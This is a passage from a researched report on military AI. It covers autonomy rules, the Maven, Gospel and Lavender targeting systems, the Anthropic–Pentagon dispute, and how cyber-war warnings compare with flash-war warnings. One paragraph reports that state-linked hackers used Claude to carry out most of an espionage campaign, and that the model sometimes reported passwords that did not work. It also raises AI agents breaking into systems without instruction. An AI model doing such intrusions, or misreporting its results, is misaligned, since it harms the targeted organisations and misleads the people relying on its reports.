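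Terminal guidance is compatible with the rule if the rule concerns who approves the target and not who steers. A pilot who locks on to a truck has verified it, and the software then only has to hit it. On a stricter reading, someone would have to check the target again just before impact, and terminal guidance would often break the rule because it is meant for moments when the pilot has lost the video feed. The first reading is much more likely because Ukrainian forces use terminal guidance so openly. The word "interception" also suggests that officials may have written the rule mainly for drones that attack other drones, in which case it would barely affect attacks on ground targets.

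The same article reports that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons. Presumably the ministry has operating rules but the government has no broader policy. A ministry can change operating rules more easily than a parliament can change a law, and it can apparently make exceptions. If former minister Mykhailo Fedorov's account of the Crimean test is right, either the prohibition didn't cover tests or somebody set it aside.

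Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the idea of a human in the loop was "a nonsensical argument", because operators come under pressure to defer to a fast and authoritative machine. The Patriot crews of 2003 show that operators can defer in this way. Deference is less of a problem when a pilot finds a truck on video and then marks it, because the software hasn't proposed a target. Hoskins's objection applies better to drones like the Bumblebee, whose software offers a choice of targets.

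### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The review conference of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended on 21 November without agreement to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Governments instead gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Before the conference, the experts had agreed on elements of a possible text, but not on its legal status.

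In October, 163 states had supported a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons, and seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, brought a proposal for binding rules to Geneva. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which drew on Reuters, reports that about 100 states favoured such rules but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention works by consensus among its 128 parties, so a single objection was enough to block the proposal. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Russia dragged out the talks and that Ukraine was among the states that supported or would accept a new protocol.

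Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. Stop Killer Robots said the delay put civilians at risk. Both can be right, since this is the first mandate to develop an instrument after more than a decade of talks, but armed forces can field many drones in two years.

Even a strong treaty might do little about flash war. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those with unpredictable effects. The first prohibition would protect soldiers and civilians from drones like those in the reported Terminator test, but would still allow two swarms to shoot at each other's aircraft. The second could cover such swarms if governments agreed to judge a weapon's predictability by how it behaves against an enemy's machines as well as alone.

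## Military AI in intelligence processing and target selection

Directive 3000.09 and the proposed treaties deal with weapons that attack by themselves, but much of the AI that armed forces use every day doesn't fire anything. It searches drone video, intercepted calls and satellite images, and some of it proposes targets for people to approve. Some scholars think armed forces use AI mainly for this work. If so, the flash war warnings differ from practice partly because armed forces gave the technology to analysts instead of building it into weapons.

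What soldiers do with AI is a better test of the claim than spending, which seems to contradict it. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget contained $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy, including $9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft, $1.7 billion for uncrewed vessels and $1.2 billion, or about 9 per cent, for supporting AI software. But an aircraft is expensive whatever its software can do, and the attack drones on the Pentagon's public list mostly leave the choice of target to a person.

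### From sensor data to an approved target

Systems that support target selection reduce large amounts of sensor data to a short list of possible targets for a person to approve. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, made by the data-analysis company Palantir.

1. **Collection.** Maven takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellites, drones, radars and intercepted signals.
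2. **Detection.** Vision models, which developers trained on millions of labelled images, find objects and classify them. Yellow boxes on the screen mark potential targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and places that nobody may strike.
3. **Fusion.** Software combines reports that seem to concern the same object. A radar track, a phone signal and a drone picture from one field may become a single entry on the map.
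4. **Ranking.** Software puts the candidates in order and suggests how to attack them. Maven has a tool that proposes an aircraft or other weapon, and a munition, for each target.
5. **Approval.** A person accepts or rejects the proposal.
6. **Attack.** A crew carries out the strike.

The formal human decision comes at the fifth step, but people have already influenced the list by labelling images and setting how confident the software must be before it reports something. The approver can reject a false alarm but won't know what the software missed, such as an ambulance parked behind a rocket launcher.

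The earlier steps may also stop involving people. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, whose agency then ran Maven, said it would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026, according to a passage of the Tom's Hardware article copied by SoylentNews. No person would help produce or distribute it. A commander who acts on such a report may be the first person to look at the evidence.

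### Maven's users, contracts and strikes

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to label objects in drone video. Google was the first partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. The Pentagon awarded Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million in 2024 and raised the ceiling by $795 million a year later because officials expected many more users, according to DefenseScoop (2025). A contract record on HigherGov shows that 23 per cent of the new $1.275 billion ceiling, or about $290 million, has been used. The $13 billion in the Tom's Hardware headline is not the price of Maven.

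The number of users has grown faster than the spending. Defense Daily's *Maven Adoption Quadruples In Past Year* reported about 20,000 users. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes a Pentagon official who said there were about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Some earlier counts conflict. Palantir's chief technology officer told Congress in 2024 that Maven had "tens of thousands" of users, but if 20,000 was four times the figure for March 2024, Maven had only about 5,000 users that month.

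Most of these people probably don't choose targets. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Maven also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, and *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data. The growth in users therefore supports the claim about information processing, but it doesn't show how much targeting has changed.

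The 2026 war with Iran is more informative. Maven reportedly allowed American forces to process 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it helped them strike 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. It is unclear how much Maven contributed, because planners would have known about many air bases and missile sites for years. Staffing at the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps is a stronger sign of change. About 20 of its people using Maven reportedly matched the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

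Ukraine's Delta is a digital map on which units combine drone video, satellite images, sensor readings and reports from people on the ground. It does more to share information than to propose targets. A brigade can see a tank that a neighbouring unit's drone has found, and someone in the brigade decides whether to attack it. Ukraine has also connected Delta to software that recognises vehicles in drone video, which automates some of the detection.

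### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's army has used two better-known systems in Gaza. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, mainly proposes buildings, tunnels and other sites as targets, while Lavender rates people. The Washington Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems for an investigation that the NZ Herald reprinted.

Before Gospel, analysts confirmed each target with at least two independent sources, and then a senior officer and a military lawyer had to validate it. According to Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, analysts could find 50 new targets a year in Gaza, while Gospel produced 100 a day. One former officer said image recognition cut the search for things like a buried rocket launcher from a week's work to 30 minutes.

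On 2 November 2023 the Israeli army announced that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. At 100 a day, Gospel would have produced only about 2,600 targets in the 26 days since Hamas attacked Israel. Either the system had become much faster, or the army was counting targets that analysts had found earlier. By mid-December Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

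Lavender scores how likely a person is to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. A person's score could rise if they were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changed phones or addresses. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham, reported that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. In a later podcast, +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham said that the army treated anyone who scored above a chosen threshold as a militant. Lowering the threshold would add people to the list without any new evidence against them.

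Ynetnews reports that an intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions and found 90 per cent of them correct, and that the army then approved extensive use of the system. If that rate held for all of the 37,000 people it marked, about 3,700 were marked wrongly. The true number could be higher or lower, depending on who counts as a militant. Fortune (2024) reports that the data included some civil defence workers, but notes that it couldn't verify the unnamed sources' claims.

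Israel's army, the IDF, denies much of this. It told the Guardian that the system was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, that it used no AI to identify militants or predict who is one, and that its directives require analysts to examine every target independently. Soldiers may have ignored those directives, so the army's account of its rules and the soldiers' accounts of what happened could both be true. But three people told the Washington Post that the system scored people by how likely they were to be members of a militant group. Such a score is a prediction, so their account contradicts the army's denial.

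In the war with Iran, Israel has also used AI to find individual leaders. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a classified platform that searches data from hacked street cameras, payment systems and internet connections for clues to their movements. Killing a leader could widen a war far more than a clash between drones would, even if the decision to kill was made slowly.

### Language models and the dispute with Anthropic

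According to a Reuters report in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), Maven also uses Claude, a large language model made by the American company Anthropic. Palantir says that its software doesn't make lethal decisions and that people select and approve the targets.

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about which uses of Claude to allow. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (27 February 2026) says the company supported all lawful national security uses except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic excluded the weapons because, it said, current models aren't reliable enough and would endanger both soldiers and civilians. After months of negotiations, Hegseth announced that he would have Anthropic designated a supply chain risk.

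On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge wrote that openly enforcing such restrictions isn't the kind of risk the law covers. In a related case, another judge ruled against the government in August.

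The Pentagon clearly wanted to keep the option of putting Claude in autonomous weapons, or at least didn't want a supplier to rule it out, but the public statements in the dispute don't show that it planned to do so. Anthropic said that, to the best of its knowledge, its exceptions hadn't affected a single government mission.

Anthropic's objection also did not cover Maven. In a later statement, Anthropic said its exceptions concerned broad areas of use and that operational decisions belong to the military. Software that proposes targets doesn't make a weapon fully autonomous if a person approves each target, and the published wording sets no minimum time for that approval.

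### Why data processing came first

Anthony King, who studies war at the University of Exeter, argues in *AI, Automation, and War* (2025) that armed forces use AI mainly to process data for intelligence, planning and targeting. He thinks talk of killer robots has distracted people from this use and from the partnership between armed forces and technology companies that made it possible.

King's account fits Maven and Delta well, and the quarrel with Anthropic shows how much the partnership matters. The account fits small attack drones with terminal guidance and Russia's V2U less well, so it may describe the first wave of military AI better than the second.

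His category of data processing is also very broad, and flagging something is hard to separate from choosing it as a target. An early RUSI analysis suggested that a system like Gospel could indicate areas that deserved attention without producing finished targets. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a later RUSI piece by the same writer, says that the reporting on Lavender had challenged many assumptions and that the army's use of AI seemed to be more about speed than accuracy.

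The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay explain in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) why people remain in the process. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which raises the value of the things people use with it, namely good data and judgement. By judgement they mean deciding which outcomes matter and by how much. A model might estimate that a strike will kill ten civilians, but that estimate doesn't determine whether the target is worth ten lives.

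On this theory, armed forces can safely automate a task when the data are good and the judgement is clear in advance. A ship's defensive gun nearly meets both conditions, since a crew wants to destroy any missile flying at the ship. Finding militants in a city is much harder. Lavender's reported indicators included changes of address and phone, but people who flee their homes also change addresses, and sometimes phones. Such changes could have become common soon after the bombing began, even if they had been suspicious before.

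Evidence from Gaza supports the claim that judgement becomes more valuable. A former legal adviser to the Israeli army told the Washington Post that in 2014 the army accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights organisation that collects soldiers' testimony, put the limit in the later war at about 15 civilian deaths for a low-level militant. People set those limits, and each limit applied to far more strikes because software supplied so many targets.

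But even if judgement is as valuable as Goldfarb and Lindsay argue, an army may still exercise less of it. In Gaza, commanders made a few general decisions and reportedly cut the checks on individual targets. The Pentagon also reduced its capacity for careful review in some areas. Hegseth halved the staff of its operational testing office and closed a centre for protecting civilians, according to a Brennan Center report described in the SoylentNews copy.

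### Approval within seconds

As with the Patriot crews of 2003, calling these systems human-directed means little if people approve whatever the software recommends, for example if an officer checks only that the person Lavender has flagged is a man.

There is a fair amount of testimony about how long Israeli officers spent on this, and much less about other armies.

| Account | Reported check |
|---|---|
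| Officer quoted by +972 Magazine | About 20 seconds per person, to make sure the target was male |
| People interviewed by the Washington Post | Three minutes to five hours per Gospel or Lavender target, but sometimes only the target's sex, or nothing |
| Israeli army | Independent examination and individual assessment of every target, with no times given |

The officer who gave the shortest figure also said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp" (quoted in Longreads, 2024). The original article describes this practice in the first weeks of the war, but Abraham said in the podcast that the target's sex was the only check for "many, many months". According to the Washington Post, the army at first cut the number of pieces of human intelligence required to corroborate a Lavender prediction from two to one. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops then attacked without any.

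Some officers evidently did spend hours on a target, so approval wasn't always a formality. But the quickest check only confirmed that the target was a man, so it couldn't correct Lavender's most likely error, marking a civilian man as a militant.

Reviewing each of 37,000 people for twenty seconds would take about 206 hours, which one officer could work through in five or six weeks. Reviewing each person for five hours would take 185,000 hours. The army's target centre had about 300 soldiers, so a review that thorough would have taken all of them eleven weeks of eight-hour days with no days off. That would have been slow but possible. The short reviews resulted from commanders' choices about staffing and the pace of bombing, which the software didn't force them to make.

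The same applies to Maven. Whitworth said it can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, which would give each member of a 20-person team 72 seconds per recommendation. At the average rate of strikes in Iran, 20 people on duty around the clock could each have spent about 84 minutes per target. The real staffing isn't public, so this shows only that the pace of strikes left time for proper review, not that anyone carried one out.

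None of these accounts gives a rejection rate. Lavender's reported 90 per cent accuracy measures how often the software was right, not how often officers overruled it. If that figure is correct, careful reviewers should have rejected about one name in ten. Even a published rejection rate would be hard to interpret if it were low, because officers reject few proposals both when the software is good and when they don't check its output.

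The objection is therefore right about target selection. In parts of the Gaza campaign, counting each strike as human-directed understates how much software contributed to choosing the target. The objection matters less for flash war, because somebody still had to order each strike and a crew had to carry it out. Hamas also had no comparable system that could respond within seconds. If two countries with such systems fought each other and both approved proposed targets in 20 seconds, software could set much of the pace of the fighting even though a person approved every strike. Even then, flight times would give leaders minutes or hours to stop the next round of strikes.

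## Cyber Pearl Harbor warnings as a comparison

For more than 30 years, American officials and security experts have warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack through computer networks that would kill people and paralyse the country. It hasn't happened, and a sceptic might expect that a flash war won't either. The cyber warnings have had longer to come true, and researchers have counted what hackers did in that time.

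### From Schwartau to Panetta

Winn Schwartau, a writer on computer security, was using the phrase "electronic Pearl Harbor" by 1991. One journalist later accused him of coining it to promote a novel. A collection of old predictions at Elon University quotes Ronald Gove of Science Applications International, a large defence contractor, as saying in 1995 that an electronic Pearl Harbor was coming and that an attacker needed only a PC, a modem, "a little skill and a lot of patience". *An Electronic Pearl Harbor?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 1998, called the government's evidence shaky and noted that the threatened blackouts were still only scenarios.

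The best-known warning came from Leon Panetta, then US defense secretary, on 11 October 2012. According to Lawfare's transcript, *SecDef Panetta Speech on Cybersecurity*, he said attackers could derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminate the water supply of major cities or shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. In the most destructive scenarios, they would launch several such attacks at once, alongside a physical attack. The result, he said, "could be a cyber Pearl Harbor", with physical destruction and loss of life.

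Panetta gave no date or probability, so nobody can prove his prediction wrong. He had sounded more confident in June 2011, when he told senators there was a "strong likelihood" that the next Pearl Harbor could be a cyberattack (Gartzke, *The Myth of Cyberwar*, 2013). But that was a claim about what form the next Pearl Harbor would take, not about whether one was likely.

The parts of the 2012 speech about the present have held up better. Panetta said that foreign hackers were probing the systems that control electricity, water and chemical plants, and that some had got in. He described Shamoon, a virus that had ruined more than 30,000 computers at the Saudi oil company Aramco two months earlier. He then urged Congress to pass a stalled cybersecurity bill. Garamone's *Panetta spells out DOD roles in cyberdefense* (2012), an official account, noted that he had warned of a cyber Pearl Harbor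 "many times".

Sean Lawson and Michael Middleton, who study public argument at the University of Utah, examined how the phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" was used in American debate from 1991 until just before Russia's interference in the 2016 presidential election. Their *Cyber Pearl Harbor* (2019) combines content analysis, which sorts and counts uses of the phrase, with a close reading of the rhetoric. They found that the phrase's meaning changed little. It referred to catastrophic physical damage from attacks on critical infrastructure. Government officials did most to spread the idea, and news media repeated it uncritically. The warnings were often vague about the attacker and often lacked supporting evidence.

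*How We Stopped Worrying about Cyber Doom and Started Collecting Data* (Valeriano and Maness, 2018) reports that, in an earlier version of that study, people used the phrase for threats to civilian infrastructure 45 per cent of the time and for events that had happened only 33 per cent of the time. The second figure is less damning than it looks, because warnings are normally about things that haven't happened yet. The vagueness about the attacker is a better reason for suspicion. Infowarrior's *Stop saying 'cyber Pearl Harbor'*, a 2012 mailing-list post, complained that nobody could say who the Japanese were in the analogy. It suggested that the best candidate might be the United States, after reports that the US government had helped to create Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme.

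### Why Rid and Gartzke were sceptical

Rid (2012), in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place*, argued that cyber war had never happened, wasn't happening and was unlikely to happen. He defined cyber war as a potentially lethal, political act of force, carried out through malicious code to get something from the other side. Stealing secrets, on any scale, doesn't meet this definition.

Rid thought that Stuxnet, the obvious counterexample, mainly showed how difficult such attacks had become. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2012), he argued that its makers had needed impeccable intelligence about their target and probably a great deal of money, which is far more than the PC and modem Gove mentioned. Rid therefore thought the advantage might be shifting to the defence.

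Stone, in *Cyber War Will Take Place*, replied that the debate needed a more systematic account of how force, violence and lethality are related. He had a point, since someone who wrecked every transformer in a country without killing anybody would have used force in any ordinary sense of the word. Gartzke, a political scientist, considered the definition of war less important than what cyberattacks can achieve, since they could replace war without counting as war themselves.

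Gartzke accused those who warned of cyber war of arguing "from opportunity to outcome" by describing what hackers could do and neglecting why they would do it. He asked what an attacker would gain. Pedestrians at a crossing walk in front of a waiting car without worrying, even though the driver could kill them, because the driver has no reason to.

Gartzke saw two problems for an attacker. First, most of the damage is temporary. Engineers can get a power grid running again, and the victim's armed forces are then as strong as before and its government much angrier. Second, hacking makes a poor threat. A government that proves it can switch off an enemy's telephones also shows the enemy what to repair, so Gartzke called these capabilities "use and lose". Stealth bombers don't have this problem, because an enemy who knows about them still can't easily stop them.

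Gartzke then applied this to Pearl Harbor. In 1941 Japan wanted to cripple American forces in the Pacific for long enough to seize oil fields in South-East Asia and fortify its conquests. If its bombs could only have disabled ships for a few days or weeks, Japan would still have got a war with the United States, but very little of the time it needed. A cyber Pearl Harbor would therefore make sense only for a country ready to follow it with conventional force. Gartzke expected cyberattacks to appeal mostly to strong states fighting weaker ones.

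### The count of 192 incidents

Valeriano and Maness checked the warnings against a dataset of cyber incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2014. They included an incident only if at least two verifiable sources blamed a government for it, and they waited at least a year for the facts to become clear.

| Purpose | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | 97 | 51% |
| Disruption, such as taking down websites | 70 | 36% |
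| Degradation, meaning damage to the target's capabilities | 25 | 13% |

Only 5 per cent of the 192 incidents, or about ten, changed the target's behaviour, and the researchers found no clear pattern of escalation. This supports Gartzke's doubts about coercion. The Carnegie Endowment (2017) had called cyber weapons an increasingly prevalent and important tool of coercion, but although they were prevalent, they seldom coerced their targets.

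The dataset leaves out attacks that failed or went unnoticed. Valeriano and Maness argue that enough operations eventually come to light to give a representative sample. That may be true of espionage, but it is harder to believe of hackers who hide in a network and wait for a war, because they have good reason to avoid doing anything noticeable. The data also stop just before some of the most serious attacks.

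### What happened instead

| Attack | Effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, discovered in 2010 | Damaged perhaps 1,000 Iranian centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium | Iran replaced them within months |
| Ukrainian power cut, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost electricity | Up to six hours |
| Ukrainian power cut, December 2016 | Part of Kyiv lost electricity | About an hour |
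| NotPetya, June 2017 | Wiped computers at companies around the world; about $10 billion in damage, by an American estimate | Days to months |
| Viasat, February 2022 | Disabled tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Weeks, with many modems replaced |
| Volt Typhoon, disclosed in 2023 | Gave Chinese hackers lasting access to American infrastructure networks | No known disruption to recover from |

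None of these attacks is known to have killed anyone directly, and none came close to Panetta's combined scenario. The two power cuts fit Gartzke's claim about temporary damage well. In 2015 Ukrainian engineers drove to the substations and switched the electricity back on by hand.

NotPetya fits less well because its damage, though temporary, came to ten billion dollars. Russian military hackers released it through Ukrainian accounting software, and within hours it had spread to shipping lines, drug makers and even Russian companies. It is the closest of these cases to a flash war, because it moved faster than its makers could have called it back. But nobody's software retaliated, so there was no loop of automated attack and response.

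Russia launched a cyberattack on Viasat, a satellite internet company used by the Ukrainian armed forces, about an hour before invading. Gartzke had predicted almost exactly this use of cyberattacks, by a strong state against a weaker neighbour in support of an invasion.

American agencies said in February 2024 that the Chinese hacking group Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon was preparing to disrupt communications, energy, transport and water systems in a future crisis, and had been inside some networks for at least five years. If they are right, Panetta named the correct targets. But such an attack would most likely come during a war or just before one, perhaps over Taiwan, so it wouldn't much resemble the attack without warning that the Pearl Harbor comparison suggests.

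### Attacks carried out by AI

AI weakens Rid's point about cost the most. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions in each campaign. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work. Still, if software can do most of a skilled team's work, an attack needs fewer skilled people.

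The purpose was espionage, so this case belongs with the largest group in Valeriano and Maness's data. Making attacks easier doesn't give a government a new reason to black out a rival's cities. But Gartzke's argument depends on somebody deciding to attack, so it doesn't cover AI agents that break into systems nobody told them to enter.

Faster attacks also pressure defenders to automate, much as the delegation claim predicts for weapons. Two programs could then fight over a network faster than people could follow. The danger is limited for now because defensive software, like a warship's defensive gun, mostly stops the attack without striking back.

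### Where the two warnings are alike

Each warning rests on a vivid historical event. Pearl Harbor suggests a surprise attack on a country at peace, while the flash crash suggests a collapse within minutes. Lawson and Middleton argue in C4ISRNET's *Is Pearl Harbor still a valid cyber metaphor* (2019) that the Pearl Harbor image did harm by drawing attention away from operations like Russia's theft and publication of emails in 2016. They quote James A. Lewis of CSIS, who said that the United States had built a "cyber Maginot Line" around its infrastructure and that opponents went around it.

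This criticism is only partly convincing. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, had told Congress in February 2015 that "cyber Armageddon" wasn't the real threat, and the Russian operation worked anyway. Volt Typhoon later turned up in the infrastructure that Lewis thought had received too much attention. But espionage kept surprising people who expected something else. In December 2020, after hackers had entered American government networks through software made by SolarWinds, Valeriano was still arguing that the deeper challenge was how to defend against espionage. Flash war warnings could similarly distract people from events that have already happened but don't resemble two swarms starting a war by mistake, such as officers approving names from a list in 20 seconds each or a cruiser firing at its own side's jets.

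Lawson and Middleton also describe a cyber Pearl Harbor as having supposedly been imminent for 25 years. People who warn about autonomous weapons have likewise said for about a decade that time is running out, and their claims about escalation have no dates either.

Many of those who issued the cyber warnings had something to gain. Brito and Watkins (2012) argue that members of Congress, defence contractors, journalists, academics and officials each have their own motives for inflating a threat. CyberScoop's *What gets lost in 'cyber Pearl Harbor'-style rhetoric* adds that officials have used such phrases to help win funding from Congress. Flash war warnings come from a more mixed group. Some of the people issuing them run AI companies, while campaigners for a ban need attention and donations but are asking governments to give up a weapon, which doesn't bring anyone a contract. Armed forces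 and drone makers have at least as much to gain from playing the danger down, so we can't tell who is right by looking at who benefits.

In both fields, the actual harm was smaller than the warnings suggested and took different forms. Autonomous and nearly autonomous weapons have been involved in friendly fire and possibly in the deaths of three people next to a petrol station, but no war has started because of them.

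### Where the comparison fails

States have used cyber tools against each other constantly for decades, so the absence of a catastrophe is some evidence against the warnings. But the total of 192 incidents overstates that evidence, because most were spying or vandalism, which could hardly have caused a cyber Pearl Harbor. The 25 attempts to degrade the target's capabilities are a fairer test. Suppose each incident independently had a 1 in 20 chance of causing such a disaster. The chance of seeing none would be about 28 per cent over 25 incidents, compared with about 1 in 19,000 over 192, which would be low enough to safely reject the 1 in 20 figure.

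Sceptics who dismiss flash war warnings because similar warnings about cyber were wrong are relying on a weak comparison. A "cyber Pearl Harbor" had many chances to happen, while opposing unsupervised weapons have hardly ever met.

Gartzke's best argument doesn't apply to flash wars either. He thinks a cyber Pearl Harbor is unlikely because no government would gain from launching one. But a flash war would start by accident, without any government deciding to launch it, and a lack of motive does much less to prevent accidents than deliberate attacks.

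Cyberattacks also leave governments time to think. Valeriano and Maness note that it can take months to establish who carried out an attack, and a government can hardly retaliate until it knows. Two swarms within sight of each other would have no such delay if their software were already authorized to return fire.

Physical attacks may also provoke people more than cyberattacks do. Valeriano and Maness cite a study by Kostyuk and Zhukov of 1,841 cyber events in Ukraine between 2013 and 2016. The cyberattacks had no discernible effect on the battlefield and showed no escalation, but conventional attacks did bring reprisals. Drones that shoot at each other are conventional weapons in this sense, so those reprisals are a slight reason to worry about swarms, even though the cyber results are reassuring. Players also rarely escalated in the cyber war games that Valeriano and Maness mention, but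 in RAND's 2020 war game the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

The cyber record is therefore a good reason to distrust anyone who forecasts a single dramatic event without a date, such as a poisoned water supply or a war between swarms, but the danger can still be real. Panetta was right that foreign hackers were getting into American infrastructure, and a government that ignored his whole speech because it disliked the phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" would have made it easier for them.

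## Measuring how much autonomy is in use

Many scales of autonomy place each weapon on a single line from full human control to none. The common version has three positions, with a person in, on or out of the loop. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, an opinion piece about the war in Ukraine, argues that autonomy at the front falls along a continuum instead. A continuum is more realistic, but it is still a single line, and two very different drones can share a position on it.

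Suppose drone A follows a programmed route, shows its operator a truck over a satellite link, waits for approval and then dives by itself. Some Ukrainian Hornets may work like this. An operator guides drone B to the right area, and if the link then fails, the drone searches for and identifies a target by itself. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describes something closer to drone B. Each drone gets one point for every function that its software performs.

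| Function | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| Flying to the area | Software | Person |
| Choosing the target | Person | Software |
| Finishing the attack | Software | Software |
| Points | 2 | 2 |

Both drones score two out of three, but only drone B is an autonomous weapon. Giving extra points for choosing the target would separate them, but anyone who saw only the total still wouldn't know which functions had produced it.

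### Scoring each function separately

Engineers who study automation dealt with this problem long before small drones existed. A well-known scale from 1978 had ten steps, from a computer that offers no help to one that acts alone and ignores the person. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, that designers rate four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system could be near the top of the scale for gathering information and near the bottom for choosing an action.

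SIPRI and Heather Roff took a similar approach, recording weapons function by function. More recently, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2024) called for a consensus on levels of "functional autonomy" in weapons, a recommendation that Fujimoto and Benz relay.

Function scores improve on a single scale, but they usually describe a model of weapon, and the model alone is a poor guide to what happened in a particular attack. In September 2025, the standard Russian Molniya could follow an object that an operator had marked. According to Tom's Hardware, Russia is thought to have begun AI-guided test flights of the Molniya in May 2026, after months of self-targeting trials with the V2U. A single database entry for the Molniya would therefore be wrong for some of these aircraft, whichever capabilities it listed.

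### Four measures for a single attack

It is better to score each attack. Four measures cover most of what matters about human control.

1. What the person specified. This can be an object ("that truck"), a class of object ("any truck on this road") or only an area ("anything inside this square").
2. The time from the last human decision to impact. Marking a target, launching the weapon or switching on its automatic mode counts as a decision. Watching a screen doesn't, because nobody can tell afterwards whether the person was deciding anything.
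3. Whether a veto was possible. Somebody needs a working way to stop the attack and enough time to use it.
4. The size of the area searched, meaning the ground or airspace in which the weapon could have found a target. The larger it is, the less the commander is likely to know about what is in it.

VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes an attack by an American-made Bumblebee FPV drone in enough detail to score. A reconnaissance drone had picked up signs of a Russian drone crew moving into abandoned warehouses near the village of Borysivka. Jamming had brought down two ordinary FPV drones. A pilot called Lipa then flew a Bumblebee over the village while his navigator checked the picture against a digital map. Lipa locked on to the east side of a warehouse and flipped a switch. The Bumblebee dived, lost its link near the ground and hit the outer wall, and another drone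 filmed the explosion.

The Bumblebee was human-directed in this attack because the pilot had specified an object, impact probably came within seconds, the pilot could veto the strike until the link dropped, and the drone did not search an area. But precise control over what a weapon hits doesn't guarantee that its users know who is there. The pilots wanted to hit the crew, but the object they gave the software was a wall, and it is unclear whether anyone inside was hurt.

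### Four systems compared

The same measures can describe how a system typically works. Several of the values below are rough, and "est." marks an estimate. The gun is a Phalanx in automatic mode, the V2U is the later version without a modem, and the anti-radar munition is the original Harpy.

| Measure | Defensive gun | Drone with terminal guidance | V2U | Anti-radar munition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
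| Who flies it to the area | Not applicable | Person | Software | Software |
| Who chooses the target | Software | Person | Software (est.) | Software |
| Who finishes the attack | Software | Software | Software | Software |
| What the person specified | Class: objects approaching like a missile | Object | Class, within an area (est.) | Class: radars, within an area |
| Last human decision to impact | Minutes to hours (est.) | 18 seconds (est.) | 24–60 minutes (est.) | Up to two hours or more (est.) |
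| Veto possible | Yes, but with only seconds to use it | Until the link drops | No (est.) | No |
| Area searched | 7 square km (est.) | None | 4 square km (est.) | 300 square km (est.) |

The 18-second figure is based on software taking control 500 metres from the target and the drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour. Censor.NET's *Defence forces shot down Russian V2U UAV equipped with artificial intelligence* gives the V2U's speed as 60–100 kilometres an hour. At those speeds, the electric version needs between 24 minutes and an hour to fly its full range of 40–60 kilometres. The same report gives a maximum flight time of two hours.

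The areas are less certain. The gun's area is a circle with a radius of 1.5 kilometres, the distance at which it opens fire. The V2U's is based on the assumptions that its camera covers a strip 200 metres wide and that it searches during the last 20 kilometres of its flight. The Harpy's is based on the assumptions that it circles one point and can detect radars ten kilometres away. Doubling that detection distance would quadruple the area, so the Harpy's figure could easily be several times too large or too small.

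No single row is enough to judge a system. The gun's crew stays beside it and can switch it off at any time before an attack, so the long delay between the last human decision and impact is less alarming than it looks. A guided drone and a Harpy both finish their attacks without a veto, but the drone takes 18 seconds, and little can change around a truck in that time. The Harpy's two hours are long enough for a radar crew to drive into a town and switch on their radar there.

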